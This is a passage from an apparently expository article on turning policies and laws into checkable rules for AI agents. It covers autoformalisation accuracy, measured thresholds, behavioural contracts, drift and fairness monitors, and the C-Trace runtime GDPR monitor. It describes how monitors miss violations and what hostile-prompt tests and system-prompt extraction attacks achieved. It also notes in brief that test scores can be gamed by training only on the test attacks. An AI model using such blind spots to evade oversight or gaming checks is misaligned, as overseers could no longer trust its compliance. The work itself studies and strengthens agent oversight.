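The text accompanying Joshi and colleagues' payments policy requires a report only for payments above a threshold, but the code has no threshold and applies the reporting duty to every payment the treasury approves. The code also denies anything it does not explicitly permit, and it contains no permission for ordinary payments. Unless another policy allows it, the agent could not make a small payment without the treasury's approval.

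### Translating law by hand

People were translating law into logic decades before language models could attempt it. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) encoded the 1981 act that defines British citizenship. The act suited this approach because much of it consists of definitions, and chained conditions for citizenship translate naturally into rules.

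COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, documents two design choices in the program. The program treated anything it could not establish as false, which is reasonable where the act lists every case that counts. It also left vague terms such as "good character" undefined and asked the user whether they applied to the person.

Both choices also apply to agents. A monitor that assumes no approval was given when none is logged will raise false alarms whenever the log omits approvals, as happened when Kekatos and colleagues checked the AgentDojo runs. Asking a person to interpret a vague term keeps the logic simple, but leaves the hardest part of the policy outside the formula.

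The standing objection to this kind of work is that every encoding is an interpretation. Horner and colleagues point out that only a court can give an authoritative reading of a statute, and only of the provisions disputed before it. In an experiment they describe, three experienced coders separately encoded the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Only about 3% of their rules matched, even when the comparison ignored differences of wording. After the coders agreed on a shared vocabulary, the figure rose to between 26% and 53%. Encoding is also slow. Anecdotal reports suggest that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day.

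### How well language models translate

Language models have nearly eliminated the cost of producing executable rules. In *ActPlane* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.5 turned 607 policies into rules for an operating system to enforce. All compiled, meaning the software accepted them as well-formed, though two needed a second attempt. Each cost about three cents, compared with roughly $11 for a software engineer's work.

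Compiling checks only a formula's grammar, and the share of formulas with the correct meaning can be far lower than the share that compile. On the benchmark in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote valid temporal formulas for 67.4% of requirements, but only 8.3% were equivalent to the correct formula. Five worked examples raised these figures to 78.2% and 14.7%. The model often wrote grammatical formulas that named events that did not exist in the system. Clarifying the text can help a great deal. Dantas and colleagues cite work in which 86.11% of translations into temporal logic were accurate when the method resolved ambiguities interactively, compared with 44.4% when it did not.

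Results on real policies are better, though they depend on the text. Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026), in *PolicyKG*, ran a small open model over 1,663 sentences from a university's policies, which yielded 443 rules. The model correctly labelled 86.9% of the rules as obligations, permissions or prohibitions. It did much better on obligations (290 of 308) than on permissions (49 of 75), and it mislabelled 22 permissions as obligations. With an error of that kind, a student who is allowed to live off campus from the second semester would break a rule by staying on campus.

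The researchers then tested 69 of the resulting checks on made-up compliant and non-compliant cases. Precision was 97.7%, so the checks seldom raised a false alarm, but recall was 77.8%, so they missed more than a fifth of what they should have caught. On lease contracts, the same labelling method recognised almost no permissions. Leases often grant permissions with the words "shall be entitled to", and the model labelled these as duties because of the word "shall".

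Larger models avoided this confusion on an Australian code for handling telephone customers' complaints. Horner and colleagues compared rules generated by several models from 2024 and 2025 with 52 rules encoded by experts, and every duty, permission and prohibition had the right label. The models did less well on whole rules. In the most precise setup, 29 of the 36 generated rules matched an expert rule in both conditions and conclusion, and the most complete setups recovered 36 of the 52 expert rules. Some mismatches were omissions by the experts. For example, the models encoded a customer's right to information after asking for urgent treatment, which is in the code but was missing from the expert version.

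Most of these models are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so the figures probably understate what automatic translation can now do. But human experts will still disagree with each other however good the models become, and a score against one expert's encoding measures agreement with that expert. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) reports that different models' encodings of the same EU regulation can also differ substantially.

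### Valid formulas that misstate the policy

A formula can be grammatical, consistent and easy to run but still mean something different from the policy, because testing for those properties doesn't involve comparing the formula with the policy. One example Kaewsawee and colleagues use to explain their method is the rule "All students must pay tuition fees before each semester." Their formula requires every student to pay a fee, and the final check tests for at least one payment, so a student who paid once, several years ago, would pass.

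References between clauses can also fail unnoticed. In the telecoms code, a company may close a complaint with the customer's consent or after complying with certain other clauses. The models in Horner and colleagues' study created a condition meaning "complied with that clause" but never connected it to the rules they wrote for that clause. The condition could never become true, so that part of the permission had no effect.

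Human review does not reliably catch such errors. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four statements that a language model translated into code. The reviewer accepted three wrong translations. One contained a check that was always true. Another, about a satellite and the International Space Station, measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude. All three ran and looked plausible, and the errors showed up only when the translations failed tests that correct ones would have passed.

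The number of actions a set of rules blocks is also a poor measure of whether the rules match the policy's meaning. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated into code an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had encoded 23 of those rules by hand. A program checked the new rules for errors of form and contradictions, and a language model judged whether they matched the policy text. The researchers then replayed recorded runs of ordinary tasks, and the new rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to write to a record.

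Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rate to broader coverage of the policy. They may be right, since the two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing, and the agents may have skipped both steps. But rules stricter than the policy would produce the same rate. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to compare a sample of the blocked actions with the policy's text.

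Some methods limit how much a language model can get wrong. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the model only fills in a fixed form for each sentence, and an ordinary program builds the rules from the forms. A language model then translates each rule back into English and compares it with the original sentence, and a person reviews any rule that looks wrong before it takes effect. The program makes rule construction repeatable, but "determinism is not the same as correctness", as *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns, and a misread sentence produces the same wrong rule every time.

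Comparing decisions may be more practical than comparing formulas, especially for people who do not read logic. The method in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* finds cases where two encodings disagree and describes them in words for an expert. It cannot determine which encoding is right, but it gives the expert a concrete case to judge. For the office agent, the original email rule and the version that requires approval for each file would disagree about a run in which a manager approves one customer's file and the agent then sends two. An employer who understands neither formula can still decide whether the agent should have sent the second file.

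## Turning vague standards into measured thresholds

A rule about when an agent may send a file can become a formula, because each run either breaks the rule or does not. The EU AI Act also asks for "appropriate levels" of robustness and for an examination of data for "possible biases", and no single event in a trace corresponds to either phrase. Testing a system against such a standard takes four choices:

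- a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something nobody can measure directly, such as the share of attacks that a chatbot resists
- a population, meaning the attacks, tasks or people over which to measure it
- a threshold, the value at which the system passes
- a rule for uncertainty, for when the sample is too small to show which side of the threshold the system is on

Any of these choices can change whether a system meets the standard. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examined a company's marketing-text generator whose safety filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful outputs but let through 34% of subtly misleading claims. If the standard were to block 95% of bad outputs, the filter would pass when tested on openly harmful outputs but fall far short when tested on subtly misleading claims.

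### Declaring the number

Paul and Nandy's framework, also called Governance-as-Code, has 43 pass-or-fail checks based on the Act's technical requirements. The checks run automatically before release, at release and during operation, and the software files each result under the article it concerns.

| Module | Checks | Example of what a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 | the model's supplier has published a summary of its training data |
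| Output monitoring | 5 | answers do not vary with the user's demographic group |
| Oversight hooks | 7 | irreversible actions wait for a person's approval |
| Robustness testing | 9 | the system resists a large enough share of attacks |
| Risk registry | 8 | new documents in the system's search index trigger a reassessment |
| Audit logging | 7 | the log reveals tampering |

Some of these checks establish only that a document exists. The training-data check, for example, passes if the supplier's summary is present and machine-readable. The checks for robustness and bias test what the system does, so they need a measurable threshold where the Act uses vague words. Paul and Nandy require the operator to declare a number, justify it, and store the justification with the test result. They do not claim to derive the number from the Act.

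For robustness, the threshold is

τ = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ)

Here τ_baseline is the pass rate that the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and δ is the largest tolerable drop from that claim. τ_floor is the minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, eventually, an official standard. Suppose a provider claims that its chatbot resists 95% of attacks, the tolerable drop is 3 points and the floor is 90%. The threshold is then 92%. If the provider had claimed 91%, subtracting 3 points would give 88%, so the 90% floor would apply.

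A provider can therefore lower its threshold, down to the floor, by claiming less. Where a field has no agreed benchmark, the floor is also a matter of judgement. The formula also does not account for uncertainty in the measured score. A chatbot that resists 186 of 200 attacks scores 93% and passes a threshold of 92%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate (a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples) runs from about 89% to 96%.

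Bias is harder to measure, because a chatbot can disadvantage someone through its tone or its caution without refusing them anything. Paul and Nandy keep a request fixed and change one attribute of the supposed user: age band, income bracket, region or nationality, or implied gender. Software then measures eight features of each answer:

- how positive the advice is
- the balance between words of caution and words of opportunity
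- the frequency of hedging words
- the number of direct instructions
- the reading level
- the density of factual claims
- the frequency of disclaimers and refusals
- the number of explicit figures

For each feature, a statistical test checks whether the values differ between demographic groups by more than chance would explain. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% level, about a third of unbiased systems would fail at least one by chance, so Paul and Nandy apply a standard correction that requires stronger evidence of a difference in each test. The system passes if no feature differs significantly.

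They accept that these measures will miss some biases. For example, a chatbot could recommend a more expensive loan to older customers in the same tone, at the same reading level and with the same number of figures, and none of the eight features would reveal it.

### The comparison with human auditors

Paul and Nandy applied the checks to the marketing generator and to a chatbot that gives regulated advice and answers 12,000 queries a day. They compared the results with a manual audit, in which lawyers and engineers reviewed each system against the Act. The checks reproduced all eight of the audit's findings on the chatbot and all four on the generator.

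The company rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week without reassessing the system. Over six weeks, its rate of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. Of 200 test attacks, 23% extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions and 8% obtained prohibited advice. Paul and Nandy say both rates breached the declared threshold but do not give its value. The bias test used 500 queries and found significant differences in three of the eight features.

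Staff reviewed only 50 of the 12,000 daily answers, and the check flagged this as far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. This finding depends heavily on how the rule for uncertainty defines "detect". If it means a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, 59 reviews are enough, and 50 is close. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within five points, the reviewers may need about 385.

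The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours and Governance-as-Code took 18, hence the claimed 75% saving in labour. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing failures that the checks had flagged. Paul and Nandy give no hours for the generator, so the claim is based on one system. They also don't say how long it took to write the checks, assemble the attacks and settle the thresholds. A company would have to repeat some of this work for each new system.

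The perfect agreement between the checks and the audit is weaker evidence than it looks. Paul and Nandy do not report how many false alarms the checks raised, or whether the people running them already knew the audit's results. If the audit and the checks relied on the same reading of the Act, they would share any mistakes in it. Even in a blinded study, finding all 12 issues would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a method that misses about one in five.

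### Rates belong to many runs

When a lender's system rejects an applicant, the trace contains one person and one decision. A fair system and a biased one could both have produced it. Approval rates, error rates and gaps between groups are properties of many runs, so a specification for them has to apply to a set of traces. Similarly, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) argue in *Governing What You Cannot Observe* that a monitor needs a window of recent actions to detect a change in an agent's behaviour, and accumulated counts for each group to detect bias.

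Suppose a company wants to show that its office agent breaks the email rule in fewer than 0.1% of runs. If it finds no violations in 3,000 independent runs, the 95% upper bound, calculated as it was earlier for Huang's telephone data, is 0.0998%, just below the threshold. A single violation would raise the bound to about 0.16%. The company would then need about 4,700 runs in total, with no further violations, to bring the bound below 0.1%.

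The bound also depends on how many different tasks the runs cover and what share of violations the checking program catches. If the 3,000 runs are 30 attempts at each of 100 tasks, the cautious choice for n is 100, which raises the bound to about 3%. If the program catches only 77.8% of violations, as Kaewsawee and colleagues' checks did on made-up cases, finding no violations is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.13%.

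For fairness, suppose a lender's policy allows approval rates for two groups to differ by at most five percentage points. The lender approves 620 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 580 of 1,000 in the other, so the observed gap is four points. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.62 × 0.38/1000 + 0.58 × 0.42/1000) ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval is the observed gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from −0.3 to 8.3 points. It contains values on both sides of the limit, so the data leave the question undecided. If the observed gap stayed at four points, settling it would take about 18,400 applicants in each group.

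Whether the lender passes in the meantime depends on the rule for uncertainty:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| pass if the observed gap is below five points | pass |
| pass unless the gap differs significantly from zero | pass |
| pass only if the whole interval is below five points | no pass |
| fail only if the whole interval is above five points | no fail |

Governance-as-Code's bias test follows the second rule, which favours small samples. With 100 applicants in each group, a lender that approved 66 from one and 53 from the other would pass despite a 13-point gap. With 100,000 in each group, a lender with a half-point gap would fail. *AgentAssay* (2026), which presents a method for testing agents, uses a version of the third rule. An agent passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its pass rate clears the threshold, which gives the operator a reason to collect more data.

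The choice of proxy matters just as much. Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, stresses that fairness measures can disagree about the same system. In the lending example, suppose that 700 applicants in the first group and 633 in the second could repay. If the lender approves 80% of those who could repay and 20% of those who could not, in both groups, it approves 620 applicants in the first group and 580 in the second. There is then a four-point gap in overall approval rates but no gap among applicants who could repay, and more data will not settle which measure is right.

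Runtime fairness monitors do this kind of calculation while a system operates. The computer scientist Thomas Henzinger and colleagues have developed monitors that update an estimate of a system's fairness after each decision and require no knowledge of how the system works inside. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) covers systems whose decisions change the population they evaluate. For example, a bank's loans affect its customers' credit scores, and the scores affect later loans, so a lending rule that treats equal scores equally can widen the gap between two groups over time.

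*Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) extends the method to systems whose state the monitor can only partly observe. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) uses a model of coin tosses to distinguish the fairness of past outcomes from the fairness of the probabilities behind them. The lender's recorded gap is four points, so its past outcomes are within the five-point limit, but data on 2,000 applicants cannot establish whether the underlying probabilities are also within it.

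Continuous monitoring can invalidate an ordinary 95% bound, which holds only for one look at a sample whose size was fixed in advance. A team that checks a dashboard every day and stops when the number looks good has many chances to be wrong. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* describes a certificate that remains valid no matter when the team stops. In the paper's tests, the rate of false certificates never exceeded 4.71%.

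### Contracts with a stated probability

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, puts the probability into the requirement itself. A contract has hard rules, which the agent should never break, and soft rules, which it may break briefly. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract if two conditions hold over a session:

- With probability at least p, the agent follows every hard rule at every step.
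- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it follows drops below 1 − δ, the share is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

For the office agent, the approval rule would be hard, since nobody can take back a file once it has left the company. Rules about tone would be soft. With ten soft rules, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent may break one soft rule at any time. If it breaks two at once, it has three steps to recover.

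An agent's calculated compliance rate rises sharply if corrected violations count as acceptable. In Bhardwaj's example, an agent follows its rules with 99% probability at each of 100 steps, so it completes a session without a violation only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it corrects 95% of its violations in time, the chance of a session without an uncorrected violation is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%, even though the agent breaks its rules just as often.

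The notation is not yet stable. *AgentAssay* describes the same definition differently, with k as a number of consecutive observations and δ as a limit on drift. Two companies could therefore report the same three values and mean different things.

Bhardwaj tested seven models on financial-advice tasks, running each model for 30 sessions with a contract and 30 without one. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the agents followed 12 rules. Two models had perfect scores on the hard rules. But 30 sessions without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of up to 9.5%, and these sessions may not be independent because they were three attempts at each of ten tasks. For safety-critical uses, Bhardwaj suggests that the probability of a session complying should be at least 0.99. Showing this at 95% confidence would take at least 299 independent sessions without a violation.

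Agents under a contract averaged between 5.2 and 6.8 violations of soft rules per session, and agents without one averaged between 0 and 0.3. Bhardwaj concludes that contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. However, the same evaluator scored both sets of sessions against the same rules, so it should have found violations equally well in both. Either the agents broke more rules when they had a contract, or the evaluator treated the two sets differently.

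In another experiment, Bhardwaj removed the recovery mechanism. The average number of soft violations stayed the same to two decimal places for all four models, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the sessions as independent. The definition may still be useful, but these experiments are poor evidence that contracts improve behaviour.

Each agent's failure rate is also not enough to calculate how often two agents will both fail, because their failures may be linked. Companies sometimes have a second agent check the first, and multiplying the two failure rates can greatly underestimate how often both fail. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tested this in an experiment of 18,000 tasks, which paired a model either with a copy of itself or with a different model. When both agents ran the same model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. The link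 was weaker when the models differed. If each agent fails on 10% of tasks, a 90% overlap means that both fail on about 9.5% of tasks, while multiplication predicts 1%. Ignoring the link is harmless in a chain where every agent has to succeed, because agents that fail together leave more tasks on which no agent fails.

### Several scores at once

Policies usually contain several standards, and a single average can hide a failure on one of them. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) proposes governance profiles, which give each criterion i a weight wᵢ and a minimum threshold θᵢ. A model receives a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 on each criterion, and its overall score is the weighted sum of the sᵢ, with weights that add up to 1. A model that falls below the minimum on any criterion is ineligible, whatever its overall score.

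Suppose a profile gives privacy a weight of 0.5, transparency 0.3 and robustness 0.2. A model that scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 on these criteria gets 0.825 overall, which looks good. But if each criterion has a minimum of 0.6, the model's robustness score rules it out. The minimums prevent good privacy from making up for poor robustness, but someone still has to choose both the minimums and the weights.

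In Dussert's system, other language models act as judges and produce the scores. Dussert tested four of these judges on 49 annotated cases covering five criteria, with four yes-or-no questions per case. In the original question order, the judges agreed with the annotations on 51.5% to 71.9% of the questions, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing.

Reordering the questions changed some results considerably: one judge's agreement on privacy fell from 77.5% to 52.5%. Some judges also described a violation correctly in their reasoning and then marked the answer as compliant. The judges were small models that run on a laptop, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do much better.

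Dussert also assigned each criterion to the judge that did best on it. This raised agreement to 72.6%, compared with 69.1% for the best single judge averaged over three question orders. The gain is probably overstated, because Dussert used the same cases to choose the judges and score the result. Each criterion had at most ten cases, and Dussert puts the uncertainty in its agreement rate at about 30 percentage points either way. With that much uncertainty, comparing a score with a minimum of 0.6 shows little.

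Dussert's system refers a case to a person when judges disagree, on the theory that disagreement signals a legal grey area. It might, but judges this unreliable will also disagree about clear cases.

### When behaviour or use changes

A threshold test compares a system with a sample from the past. Drift, a change over time in the system's behaviour or in how people use it, can make that sample misleading.

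An agent's rate of violations can rise above the limit even if the agent itself does not change. Suppose the office agent breaks the email rule in 0.05% of ordinary cases and 2% of legal requests. If legal requests are 1% of its work, the overall rate is about 0.07%, within a 0.1% limit. If they grow to 10%, the rate rises to about 0.25%, which is over the limit. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* therefore specifies the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents that each certificate covers, and the certificate does not apply to any others.

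Paul and Nandy check for causes of drift as well as changes in outputs. Their software stores a digital fingerprint of the chatbot's document collection and triggers a reassessment whenever the fingerprint changes. This check detected the first of the weekly rebuilds. The fingerprint does not change when customers begin asking about a new kind of loan, so the framework also compares the distribution of recent outputs with an earlier one.

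Marín and Chaudhary likewise compare an agent's recent actions with a reference distribution. They also describe how monitoring can produce bias. If a monitor has little data on a group, it may set stricter limits for that group and block more of its transactions. It then records the blocked transactions as anomalies, which seem to justify the strict limits. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet tested their system quantitatively.

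Bhardwaj's drift score combines the share of broken rules with a measure of how far recent actions differ from a reference period. The score D runs from 0 to 1, and Bhardwaj models its changes with the equation

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is a constant push away from the contract, γ is the strength of the contract's correction, and σ dW is random noise. The correction grows with D, so on average the score settles at α/γ, where the two balance.

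This result holds if drift follows the equation. In 12-turn sessions, GPT-5.2's score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.169 by the last turn, so the sessions ended too early to show whether it would settle. Bhardwaj also derives that average drift stays below 1 when γ exceeds α, but the average of a score capped at 1 can never exceed 1 anyway.

Comparing an agent's actions with a reference period can produce false alarms and miss violations. At tax time, customers may ask for more files, and an agent that sends them all with approval will trigger an alarm without breaking any rule. Bhardwaj acknowledges this kind of false alarm. If the agent was already sending files without approval during the reference period, continuing to do so will not count as a change. A drift alarm is a good reason to test again, but it does not establish a violation.

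A fairness monitor that averages over more decisions gives a more precise estimate but is slower to detect change. The method of Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik assumes that the process behind the decisions is statistically stable. If 10,000 decisions with no gap between groups were followed by 1,000 with a ten-point gap, a simple running average would report a gap of about 0.9 points. A monitor that used only the latest 1,000 decisions would detect the gap sooner, but its confidence interval would be more than three times as wide.

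Dussert's system suspends a model whose compliance score falls below a threshold, though Dussert has not validated this on data from real use. An update to the judge could lower the score even if the model has not changed. Rescoring a fixed set of old answers after each update would help distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the model.

### Is the threshold easier than the standard?

One objection is that a threshold replaces the standard with something easier to meet. An operator that picks its own proxy, population and limit has an incentive to pick a combination that its system already meets. The marketing company could have tested its filter only on openly harmful text and reported 99.2%. Once the test is fixed, developers can also improve the score without improving the system, for instance by training a chatbot to resist only the 200 attacks in the test set.

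Paul and Nandy reply that vague standards also require such choices. An auditor who decides that a system's robustness is "appropriate" applies a threshold without stating it. When the operator declares the number, its source and the reasoning, others can dispute them. Paul and Nandy also warn that a pass covers only the encoded criteria, thresholds and proxies.

This is a good reply to the charge of hiding a choice, but it does not make the choice good. It also works better for thresholds than for proxies. A critic who thinks a five-point limit is too loose can propose three points and recalculate, but a critic of the bias test first has to notice that none of the eight features records the price of the recommended loan, and then needs the chatbot's actual answers to measure it.

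To contest a choice, people also need access to the evidence and someone with the authority to order a change. If the company keeps the evidence private, a customer who is told only that the system passed cannot dispute the result. The lender could publish its approval counts, its five-point limit, and its reasons for choosing both the limit and the measure. An applicants' association could then recompute the interval, or argue that the lender should compare approval rates only among applicants who could repay.

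## Recording an agent's behaviour so that rules can be checked

Formulas and thresholds apply to records of behaviour, so even a precise rule cannot be checked if the record leaves out a detail the rule depends on. Huang proves that if two runs leave the same record and only one of them breaks the rule, no checker that uses only that record can be right about both. The checker gets the same input for both runs, so it gives them the same verdict, which must be wrong for one of them.

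Suppose the office agent's log lists the tools it used but not the files they handled. In one run, a manager approves Ms Lee's file and the agent sends it. In another, the manager approves the same file but the agent sends Mr Cruz's. Both logs read "approve, send". The rule that each file needs its own approval, G(send(x) → O approve(x)), holds in the first run and fails in the second. A very capable model reading the logs might estimate how often agents send the wrong file, but it could not tell these two runs apart. Recording the file's name with each action would distinguish them.

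Huang also proves the converse. If all runs with the same record agree on whether the rule holds, then a correct checker exists, because we can assign each record the verdict its runs share. But we may not know how to write that checker. For example, a complete copy of an email may settle whether it is misleading, but a program may still get it wrong.

### What the agent, a gate and an assessor can see

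The agent chooses each action using the text it has produced and received so far. Before the system carries out an action, a gate has the same text and the proposed action. An assessor has the finished log and sometimes facts that the agent never had.

Four of Huang's 20 telephone rules use facts about the simulated fault that the benchmark gives to the assessor but not to the agent. One of them requires the agent to check an app's permissions when the fault makes this relevant. An assessor can count the missed checks, but the agent may have had no way to know that the rule applied. The assessor also has the finished log, which shows whether a diagnostic test followed a repair. Neither the agent nor a gate can know this when the agent makes the repair.

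When a deployment has a gate, the log must distinguish actions the agent proposed from those the system carried out. Suppose the office agent tries to send an unapproved file and the gate blocks it. A log that doesn't separate the two would show a violation that never happened, while a log of only completed actions would omit an attempt that the employer would probably want to know about.

Some facts cannot be determined from any of the three, such as whether a customer's telephone contract has ended when the company's database is out of date. Huang's rule about ended contracts refers only to what a record has shown. This makes the rule checkable, but it also lets the agent restore a line whose contract has ended if the database still lists it as active.

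### Turning free text into labelled events

An agent's raw activity is mostly text: messages, tool arguments and results. The observation model is the set of rules that turns this activity into the labelled events of a trace. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) present C-Trace, a system for checking agents against parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. They regard the observation model as the system's main contribution and reuse existing tools for the logic.

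C-Trace runs between an agent and its tools, and sorts each step into one of six event types: a user message, an assistant message, a tool call, a tool result, a consent or an erasure request. It then adds two kinds of label:

- Data categories are the kinds of personal data in the event, such as an email address or a date of birth. Text patterns find them in messages and tool arguments.
- Purposes are the reasons for using the data, such as support or marketing. They come mainly from a table in which the operator assigns each tool to a purpose, plus any purpose that the request itself names.

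The operator also declares which purposes the agent may serve and which data each one needs. In the paper's main example, a shopping assistant called Shopper has three purposes: support, sales and marketing. Support and sales may use an email address and an order number, while marketing may use only an email address.

Let C(eᵢ) be the data categories in the i-th event and Π(eᵢ) its purposes. Let D be the set of declared purposes, N(π) the data needed for purpose π, and L the purposes that the operator has marked as a "legitimate interest", which the GDPR allows without consent. C-Trace checks four rules:

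| Principle | Formula, for all events eᵢ and eⱼ |
|---|---|
| Consent | if eᵢ uses personal data for a purpose π not in L, then eⱼ = Consent(·, π, yes) for some j < i |
| Purpose limitation | Π(eᵢ) ⊆ D |
| Data minimisation | if eᵢ is a tool call, then C(eᵢ) ⊆ the union of N(π) over all π in Π(eᵢ) |
| Erasure | if eᵢ = Erasure(·, s) and j > i, then eⱼ does not disclose s |

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", s identifies a person, and a dot stands for any value. The consent and erasure rules depend on the order of events, and both can be written in the temporal logic used for the office agent. For instance, the erasure rule is G(erase(s) → G ¬mention(s)).

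### One marketing email, from text to verdict

Suppose a Shopper customer has just received a refund. The customer then writes that they agreed to marketing yesterday and asks the assistant to sign them up using their email address. The application has no record of that agreement, but an agent without a monitor takes the customer's word for it and calls the marketing tool. With C-Trace, the following happens:

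1. C-Trace records the customer's message as event 8, a user message. The message does not count as a consent event, because only the application's own mechanism, such as an opt-in button or a consent register, can create one.
2. The agent proposes to call the marketing-email tool, and C-Trace records this as event 9, a tool call.
3. The text patterns find an email address in the call, so C(e₉) = {email}.
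4. The operator's table assigns the tool to marketing, so Π(e₉) = {marketing}.
5. Marketing is not in L, so the consent rule looks for a marketing consent among events 1 to 8 and finds none.
6. C-Trace blocks the call before the email goes out. It also logs the rule, the event number, the data category and the decision: ⟨consent, 9, email, block⟩.

C-Trace keeps two traces. The accepted trace leaves out blocked events, and the audit trace contains every event with its verdict, so a reviewer can see what the agent attempted and what the system allowed. C-Trace can sometimes remove unnecessary data from a call and recheck it instead of blocking it.

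If the customer did agree yesterday but the application failed to pass this on, the trace would be identical and C-Trace would block a lawful email. That is still the better error here, because it leaves one marketing email unsent, whereas accepting such claims as consent would let anyone bypass the rule.

The formulas also simplify the law. The dot in the consent rule means that anyone's consent counts, so an agent serving several customers in one run could email all of them after only one had agreed. The original office rule had the same flaw, since one approval covered every file. An earlier "yes" also satisfies the consent rule even if the customer has since withdrawn consent. The minimisation rule covers only tool calls, so an agent can ask a customer for their date of birth in a message without breaking it. The erasure rule checks whether the agent mentions the person again, but not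 whether the company has deleted their data.

Kahani and colleagues describe their formulas as one reasonable reading of the law, and operators can replace them. Exceptions to erasure, such as a legal duty to keep records, would need their own rules.

### Tests on hostile conversations

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents: Shopper, an airline assistant, a medical records assistant, and a bank's assistant for opening accounts. They put each agent through 400 conversations designed to make it break a rule, 100 for each of the four rules. Half used requests that software had reworded in various styles, and the other half opened with text from public collections of hostile prompts.

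All four agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers set it up not to refuse requests so that they could measure the monitor's protection separately from the model's own caution, which an update could remove. Without a monitor, the agents broke the targeted rule in 1,033 of the 1,600 conversations. This is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents break the GDPR, since both the conversations and the agents were set up to produce violations.

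The comparison included two filters that examine each event without remembering earlier ones. One blocks any tool call containing payment details, a date of birth, an identity number or health information. The other uses Presidio, Microsoft's tool for recognising personal data. A separate program, which the researchers call the oracle, read the resulting trace and decided whether a violation had got through. Adding up the results for the four agents gives these totals:

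| | No monitor | Keyword filter | Presidio | C-Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent violations, of 400 attempts | 318 | 313 | 311 | 0 |
| Purpose violations, of 400 | 239 | 197 | 220 | 0 |
| Minimisation violations, of 400 | 306 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Erasure violations, of 400 | 170 | 163 | 163 | 0 |
| Harmless conversations with a blocked event, of 400 | 0 | 127 | 6 | 0 |

The keyword filter stopped every minimisation violation, but it also interfered with 99 of the bank's 100 harmless conversations, because opening an account requires a date of birth and an identity number. Presidio was far more precise. Neither filter stopped many consent violations, and better recognition of personal data would not have helped, because a marketing email looks the same whether or not the customer agreed to it earlier. The problem in Huang's proof therefore applies to any filter that checks only the current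 event.

The rules partly overlap. When the researchers switched off the purpose rule for Shopper, the consent rule still blocked every purpose violation, because customers had not consented to the undeclared purpose. Switching off the consent rule let through all 100 consent violations.

### Why C-Trace missed nothing

The zeros in the C-Trace column follow from the design of the test. For consent, the oracle looks for a marketing call without an earlier marketing consent, and C-Trace blocks exactly those calls. The oracle and C-Trace use separate code, but they read the same kind of trace and the same operator's policy. So if every label is correct, C-Trace catches every violation the oracle would count. Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that this result holds "by construction". The zeros are evidence that C-Trace implements the rules correctly, but they do not measure how many violations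 it would miss in real use.

The researchers also wrote the rules in three forms: the Python program that blocks actions, a version in the policy language Rego for auditors, and temporal formulas for MonPoly, an existing monitoring program. The Python and MonPoly versions agreed on all 400 traces they both checked, and the Python and Rego versions agreed on all 720. All three received the same labelled events, so these comparisons did not test whether the labels were right.

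A language model provided a more independent check. It received the text of the relevant GDPR articles, without the formulas or the oracle's code, and judged 251 of the violations that the oracle had found. It agreed with the oracle on 88% of them overall, but the rate depended on the rule:

| Rule | Agreement with the oracle |
|---|---|
| Erasure | 100% |
| Data minimisation | 99% |
| Purpose limitation | 91% |
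| Consent | 71% |

Kahani and colleagues attribute the lower figure for consent to ambiguity about when using a support channel for another purpose requires consent. That is plausible, and it would mean that C-Trace blocks some calls that a reasonable reader of the law would allow. But the judge was GPT-4o-mini, the same model that ran the agents, so the disagreements could also be the judge's mistakes. A privacy lawyer could help settle the question by reviewing the disputed cases.

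The 88% also covers only cases the oracle had flagged as violations, so it can't be used to estimate how many violations the oracle missed. The judge flagged a violation in 4% of harmless conversations. These flags could be false alarms or problems that none of the four rules covers.

### When labels are missing

To see how much C-Trace depends on its data-category labels, the researchers randomly deleted some of them from its view of each event. The oracle kept all the labels. The table shows the share of violations that C-Trace then missed, as a range across the four agents.

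| Labels deleted | Consent | Purpose | Minimisation | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
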